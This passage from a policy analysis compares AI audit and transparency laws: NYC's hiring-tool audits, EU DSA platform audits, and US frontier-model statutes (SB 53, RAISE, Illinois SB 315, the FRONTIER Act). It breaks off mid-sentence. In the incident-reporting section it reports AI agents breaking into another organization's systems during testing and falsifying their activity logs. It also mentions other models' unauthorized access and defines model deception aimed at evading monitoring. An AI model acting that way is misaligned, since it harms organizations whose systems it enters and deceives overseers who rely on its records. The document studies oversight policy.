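The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called it "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years.

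The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because an employer that ignores the law also withholds the notice that would prompt a complaint. But the lack of complaints doesn't explain why DCWP found so little when it did check.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since gotten a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division for data-heavy investigations, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech before an October 2026 City Council hearing on AI, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's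 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

These changes make investigations more likely, but DCWP's early priorities under Levine also include pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. Repeating Wright and colleagues' count would show whether employers have responded. The city could make the result much easier to interpret by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, to explain why.

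By contrast, since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it to discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer with a badly biased tool can therefore break the law no matter how much it publishes.

### How a DSA audit works

The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then pay for an independent audit at least once a year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains.

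The auditor checks dozens of duties. Some are specific, such as telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided. Others are very broad, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and usually an overall opinion as well. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

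*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the platform must take the necessary measures after an audit. It has a month to report what it has done, and it must justify rejecting any recommendation. It sends the audit and its response to regulators and publishes both, though it may redact sensitive information. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the platform must explain itself to a regulator that can impose fines.

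### Two rounds of opinions

Platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and their second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results. KPMG, an accounting firm, audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks, but its figures are the most detailed available.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
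|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on individual duties that were negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in *Compact*, counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round. The difference probably comes from the two reports without an overall opinion, since another *Compact* article, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, reports negative conclusions for every platform except Wikipedia.

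Most overall opinions were negative even though auditors were satisfied with most individual duties. This can happen if one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. For example, a platform that has 80 duties and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one would avoid any failure less than 1 percent of the time. The results for particular duties are more informative:

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
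|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what was decided, and how to contest it | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations with expertise in illegal content | 0% | 23% |
| Publish full reports on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

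Platforms did worse on several duties to people who report content or complain about a decision. Delays were a common cause, and some platforms had no procedure for handling trusted flaggers' reports. With about 20 platforms per duty, one platform's result changes the percentage by about 5 points, so small changes mean little.

The third round of reports under the Digital Services Act began in late November 2026, and some companies have yet to publish. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies now compare how they protect children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Generative AI, which most companies treated as an emerging threat a year earlier, now appears in their assessments of every kind of harm.

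### Why the falling failure rate is hard to interpret

The drop from 11 to 6 percent may mean platforms fixed their faults. KPMG found that conclusions on recommender systems moved from "negative" to "positive with comments" for about half the platforms, and that several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors. But four of the 23 platforms were new to the second round, and KPMG's percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

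Suppose an auditor examines a platform's compliance with 50 duties and gives 5 negative opinions, a failure rate of 10 percent. The next year the Commission opens an investigation covering three of the failed duties, and the auditor declines to judge those three. The failure rate falls to 2 of 47, or 4 percent, although the platform has fixed nothing. Publishing the number of withheld opinions next to the failure rate would prevent readers from mistaking the drop for an improvement.

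Auditors also reach their overall opinions differently. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from being the only platform without a negative opinion to having the highest share of negative opinions. The auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so one fault in an article with six duties would count as six failures. This may exaggerate Wikipedia's decline, but KPMG's figures do not show by how much.

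Auditors also used different testing methods. In a controls-based test, the auditor checks that the company has a procedure and follows it, while a substantive test examines the results directly, such as how long the company took to answer each complaint in a sample. Booking.com's auditor mostly used substantive tests, many others mixed the two, and some did not consistently state in their reports which method they used for each duty. Auditors had no common approach to testing the duty to protect minors. Positive opinions on different platforms are therefore not always comparable.

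### When the platform defines the standard

Zornetta (2026) observes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that before these audits, outsiders had little means of verifying platforms' own data, and critics often questioned whether it was complete. Auditors can confirm a figure, but they also need a criterion for judging it. Holznagel (2025) found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors often took that criterion from the platform.

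The law requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way. Meta defined this as within 72 hours for Facebook, and its auditor, the accounting firm EY, had agreed not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. If Facebook were to answer 98 percent of complaints within 72 hours but only 30 percent within 24, it would do well by its own standard and poorly by a one-day standard. EY could check the 98 percent figure, but it would not say whether 72 hours is soon enough.

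Meta also set its own threshold for "frequently" posting illegal content, at seven violations in a year. The penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient. The public knows about it only because of the audit report, which is useful because regulators and campaigners can now argue about the threshold.

Holznagel found little testing of the platforms themselves. In its audit report, EY wrote that it checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of illegal content reports by inspecting a submission and seeing that a confirmation went out. EY didn't state there whether it tried different kinds of report or versions of the app. FTI Consulting, which audited X, applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and stated its benchmark.

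The biggest gap relevant to AI is in the auditing of algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY expressly gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn include similar statements. No platform received a negative opinion on its recommender system in the second round. However, those opinions cover only whether the platform describes the system's main parameters and offers an alternative without profiling, which it can do even if its recommendations keep children awake at night.

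Auditing the duties on systemic risk was hard because they are new, nobody has agreed on benchmarks for them, and the Commission may later disagree with an auditor that invents a strict one. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that most auditors responded by checking procedures. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, without deciding whether any particular feature should have had one. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law anyway, because disagreement among them would help regulators and courts settle its meaning.

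### X changes its auditor

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They belong to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors have not seen. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Holznagel can find no legal basis for this practice. It also leaves no auditor's opinion on the duties where regulators already suspect a problem.

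FTI did not follow the guidance. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still judged X's handling of systemic risks and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on it. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it.

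X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the second round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Companies can have legitimate reasons to change auditors, and some EU laws require it. Even so, the change left X with no assessment in place of its only critical one, and it probably helped lower the failure rate across all platforms.

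### Whether regulators acted

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. The Commission had been investigating the breaches since 2023, before any audit existed, so the audits did not start the case. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission under the DSA and 15 resulting investigations. Two of the investigations had ended in binding commitments and one in a fine.

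The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, as Scott and Jahangir note. AliExpress's first auditor had withheld its opinion on systemic risk. No penalty in the published record clearly began with an auditor's finding, though audits may still help investigators in ways outsiders cannot see, for example by pointing them to documents.

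### The two laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure? | The city sets the metric, and the employer decides whether its tool is covered | The EU sets the duties, and platforms often define the standards |
| Who gathers the evidence? | An independent auditor, mostly from hiring records | An auditor that the platform hires and pays |
| Who sees it? | Anyone who finds the employer's posted results | Regulators, and the public after redactions |
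| Who can act on it? | DCWP, through civil penalties | The Commission, through investigations and fines |

Many New York employers have published no audits, probably in large part because they can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In the EU, the Commission decides which platforms the law covers, and all 19 published audits in the first round. In the second round, 23 of 25 had published audits by December 2025, with Temu and the pornography site XNXX the exceptions. Part of the difference comes from scale, since 25 huge platforms are easier to monitor than thousands of employers.

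Vague criteria matter under the DSA. In the second round, 87 percent of platforms received a fully positive opinion on keeping records of their risk assessments, which is easy to check, but only 32 percent received one on identifying the risks. New York's metric is a simple division, so vague criteria cannot be the main problem there. A weakness of that metric is that it has no threshold, so a bad result triggers no duty.

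Waiting for complaints before investigating is also mainly a problem in New York, because the European Commission opens investigations on its own initiative. However, its cases are slow, and many auditors stay silent while they continue. Auditors' reliance on platforms' own benchmarks is mainly a problem in Europe, though New York employers have some similar freedom to choose which data the auditor uses.

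### Whether audits improve with time

Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply that first attempts are poor because companies need time to build records, auditors need practice, and regulators have to learn which terms need defining. DCWP's new staff and the falling failure rate under the DSA fit this account.

The protection of minors is the best example. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it is not enough for users to declare their own age, and platforms must verify age for high-risk content. Auditors can now compare a platform with a standard it did not write. In the third round, Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant.

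But FTI had also given Pornhub a negative rating the year before, and it was the firm that criticized X. Its willingness to criticize platforms may matter as much as the new guidelines. Pornhub has now received the same finding twice without changing its policy, so better audits still need the Commission to enforce their findings.

Compliance with other duties has not clearly improved. Liberties, a civil-liberties organization, compared platforms' first and second risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms describe and address threats to public debate and elections. KPMG found that procedures for assessing risk matured over the same period. Both can be right, because a company can document its procedures better while learning little more about the risks.

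The European Commission is now collecting evidence for its review of the Digital Services Act, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. Without waiting for new legislation or more experienced auditors, the Commission could usefully tell auditors whether they may withhold opinions on duties it is investigating. Albert found that it had not formally addressed this question after two rounds of audits.

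## What the law makes frontier developers disclose

Auditors of large online platforms often took their criteria from the platforms. Recent laws on frontier models make a similar arrangement official by requiring developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. California enacted the first US law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of it. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet them.

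### Who must disclose what

The three states set the frontier-model threshold at 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties, but most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but it would not need a safety framework. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, with no minimum revenue, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but none of the states'.

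| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | As in California | As in California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates |
| When do duties start? | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but a year later for the framework and audit | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
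| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review | As in California | As in California | To the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed to manage risk |
| Report at release | Public, by the day of release | As in California | As in California | To the AI Office, normally by the day of release, with a public summary where needed |
| Summary of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | To the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months | No separate summary |
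| Incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the same New York office within 72 hours | To the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Audit report | None | None | Yearly, and public in redacted form within 30 days | No yearly audit, but outside evaluations in many cases |

The state columns follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

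Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duties begin. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* puts most of them in 2028, while Wilson Sonsini puts most in 2027. The text of the act supports Wilson Sonsini. Release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and only the framework and the audit start a year later. In 2027, a large developer's release report must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most large developers should already have one because of California's law.

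In all three states, the developer chooses the measures and gathers most of the evidence. Anyone can read the framework and the release report, but only officials receive the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk. Each state's attorney general can act on them, mainly by suing for civil penalties.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested from a group of experts, then proposed principles based on the motto "trust but verify".

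*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur if they wait. Companies have much of the technical knowledge. The law therefore lets them design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives officials ways to check it. What officials learn can inform stricter or better rules later.

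SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. Officials review incident reports, employees can report violations, and the attorney general can sue a developer for making false statements or failing to follow its own framework. But the law does not require developers to let any outsider examine their records. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the law is hard to update, and recommends giving federal agencies the power to set and enforce standards.

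The same advocacy group pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a better model because it required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That comparison is out of date because the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, is close to California's law and has no such limit on releases, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But New York gave its new office the power to write further rules on reporting and publication, which could make the law easier to update.

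Singer and colleagues raise several open questions about carrying out SB 53, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. They call the law "a critical first step" and want California to expand its supply of evaluators and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led the 2025 California report and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI.

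### Frameworks and release reports

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three states sets the level of danger at which a developer must stop.

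A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the latest AI Safety Index as finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if models approached certain danger levels. The publication rule at least lets outsiders compare the old and new promises.

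Smaller frontier developers must report little more at release than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois calls for these summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare developers.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They generally have to keep the original for five years and describe and justify each redaction, so readers can tell that a passage is missing. But large developers only have to summarize their risk assessments, and readers can't tell what a summary leaves out.

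### Models that stay inside the company

Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone else. A developer does not have to publish a release report for a model that only its employees use, however capable the model is. The periodic summaries of internal risk are meant to cover these models.

The rules for reporting catastrophic risk from internal use have two weaknesses. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, so it can send very little if it does little assessment. In California it can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one, while in New York the office must agree to the change. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, though, which gives officials some basis for asking why a summary is thin.

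### An incident that nobody had to report

The states' definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

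- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

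A thief could therefore copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in the first major test of this definition. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by models from Anthropic and Meta.

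The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's findings. The break-in therefore arguably belonged in the fourth category, though OpenAI would have had to report it only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

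New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so shorter deadlines would not have helped. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if no one is killed or injured.

The break-in also persuaded OpenAI, the developer involved, to support stronger rules. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that the company asked in August for wider safeguards in SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The break-in would have been covered by a rule requiring developers to report any case in which a model accesses another organization's computers without authorization.

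### What the first year of filings has shown

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal where developers file incident reports and internal-risk summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there. California, New York and Illinois all exempt these filings from public-records law. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the public gets only anonymous, combined information in yearly reports. Those reports begin in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

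As a result, California's first filings have revealed very little to the public, and legislators are not much better informed. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which oversees the law. Her remark isn't evidence that companies broke it.

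Confidentiality keeps more from the public than redaction does, because people can still read most of a redacted framework, but nobody outside government can read an incident report. California has good reasons to keep some details private, such as unfixed software flaws, but it could still publish the number of reports every few months. There are so few frontier developers, however, that even a short description of an incident might identify the company, so the anonymous reports may be very vague.

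### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, an outside check that California had dropped. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have shown that it can do the work, and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that hires such experts could therefore qualify.

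*Conflicts of interest.* Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The act does not bar auditors who recently worked for the developer or hope to work there next, but the audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff, though some experienced auditors consider interviews more useful than documents.

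*Findings.* The report must cover these points, and the lead auditor must sign it:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used

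Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer that received its report on September 1, 2028, would have to publish by October 1. But the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

Regulators may be unable to check whether a redaction is justified, which is a serious weakness. They can ask for access to the report, but the act again describes this as access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to have some, but the act does not explain how they would get them.

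The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, release reports and internal risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section, but an auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The audit is a compliance audit, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards".

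### Employees as a source of information

Employees can tell officials things that the required documents leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to any employee who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

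Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

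Illinois has similar protections for covered employees. It also amended its general whistleblower law to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new act. The amendment protects employees who report violations, but not necessarily those who report dangers that break no rule. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws.

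A dispute at OpenAI illustrates another gap. In October 2026 the company dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

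The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show what information the researchers shared or which rules applied to it, so it is unclear who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound concern. Even if the researchers' concern was sound, SB 53 might not have protected them. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, and an outside evaluator is none of these. Illinois uses nearly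 the same list for covered employees, but its broader rule on violations does not limit whom an employee may tell.

Whistleblower protection also matters for audits, because employees who fear dismissal will tell an evaluator less. METR, for example, relied partly on conversations with OpenAI's researchers when it investigated the July break-in. Legislators could add auditors to the list of people employees may safely report to. Auditors already work under confidentiality rules, so this would put fewer secrets at risk than protecting disclosures to the press.

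### Harm below the level of catastrophe

These state laws offer almost nothing to people who worry mainly about loans, jobs or housing. A credit model that wrongly refused 100,000 applicants would not meet the states' definition of catastrophic risk, because it would not kill anyone or destroy property. MS Law Group notes that SB 315 is not a typical AI bill about bias or consumer disclosures.

Defenders can reply that other laws deal with such harms. The New York and Illinois acts add to existing duties without replacing them, and Illinois already prohibits employers from using AI to discriminate. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers.

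The reply is only partly convincing, because many discrimination laws apply mainly to the employer or lender that uses a system and do not make the developer publish what it knows about unequal results. The EU treats the two kinds of harm together to some extent. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and its code gives developers 15 days to report such breaches.

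### Three states, three sets of filings

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A developer that has a critical safety incident may have to report it to three state governments, on two different deadlines. In New York and Illinois, the developer must also file a statement identifying its main owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

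Others see the three laws as one system. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that they share their scope, definitions and core duties and form "a coherent compliance regime". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes a common template. New York moved closer to that template in 2026 by adopting California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

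The texts mostly support this second view. Each state requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, so a developer could write one report and send it to all three within 72 hours. One framework should also satisfy all three states. The main extra burden is the audit Illinois requires. All three laws also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal law that the state has designated. But none lets a developer comply by following another state's law, so the burden will grow if the states amend their laws differently.

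### Rules that companies write for themselves

The remaining objection is to SB 53's whole design. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledges that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

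In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly ignore its own voluntary framework, but now the attorney general can sue it for doing so.

A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum standard gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose developer A commits to withhold any model that solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and developer B commits to "take appropriate measures" if a model poses a significant hacking risk. Both release a model that solves 60. A has clearly violated its framework, while B can argue that its measures were appropriate. An Illinois auditor would report a deviation for A and might find none for B. New York's requirement for detail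 could narrow this gap if the state's office enforces it.

California may change its disclosure rules. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office released the resulting recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incidents. The legislature would have to turn many of these proposals into law. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a bill passed in 2027 without an urgency clause would normally apply from 2028.

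## Who chooses the auditor and the test

California's November proposals would require developers to undergo independent testing, but somebody would still have to choose the testers and decide what counts as a pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in the House of Representatives, each of the largest developers would hire a private verifier licensed by the government. Under the 2026 White House accord on AI, a company can hire any auditor it likes.

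### Three sizes of developer

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as the state laws, then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

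| | Revenue | AI spending | Required outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the AI spending thresholds to enter a tier. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would count as large, although most duties under the state laws would not apply to it. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending would need the audit but not the assessment.

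A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with two useful additions. The auditor would have a right to interview staff, and the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that auditors check. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer pass by following a very weak framework.

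### What a licensed verifier would do

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license to judge whether the developer's rules and safeguards are good enough. The process would go like this:

1. The under secretary writes the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
2. An applicant submits a plan. It lists the applicant's benchmarks, metrics, methods and staff qualifications, and explains how the applicant will keep its methods up to date and check that developers correct their faults.
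3. The under secretary grants a license after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks advise on the decision.
4. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
5. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.
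6. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the under secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The under secretary can read the full report and rule on whether a redaction is too broad. Audit opinions go out of date quickly, so the bill also gives the IVO seven days to report new information that overturns a favorable finding.

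An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. If the IVO finds a less serious failure, the developer must say what it intends to do, but the bill itself does not forbid it to keep using a model whose safeguards the IVO considers inadequate. The under secretary's rules would determine when the developer must make corrections.

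The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28 of that year. If the first such license followed on January 1, 2028, developers would have until January 1, 2029, to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that summer.

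### How an IVO could lose its license

The under secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan is misleading, if it departs seriously from the plan, if it loses its independence or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to document the faults they find.

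Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill protects a licensed IVO from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. Seriously injured people and the families of those who died could sue only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A business that lost everything could not sue the IVO. The main risk for a careless IVO would therefore be losing its license, so it matters a great deal whether the under secretary could tell that an assessment was wrong.

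### The benefit-risk standard

The IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. The model passes if

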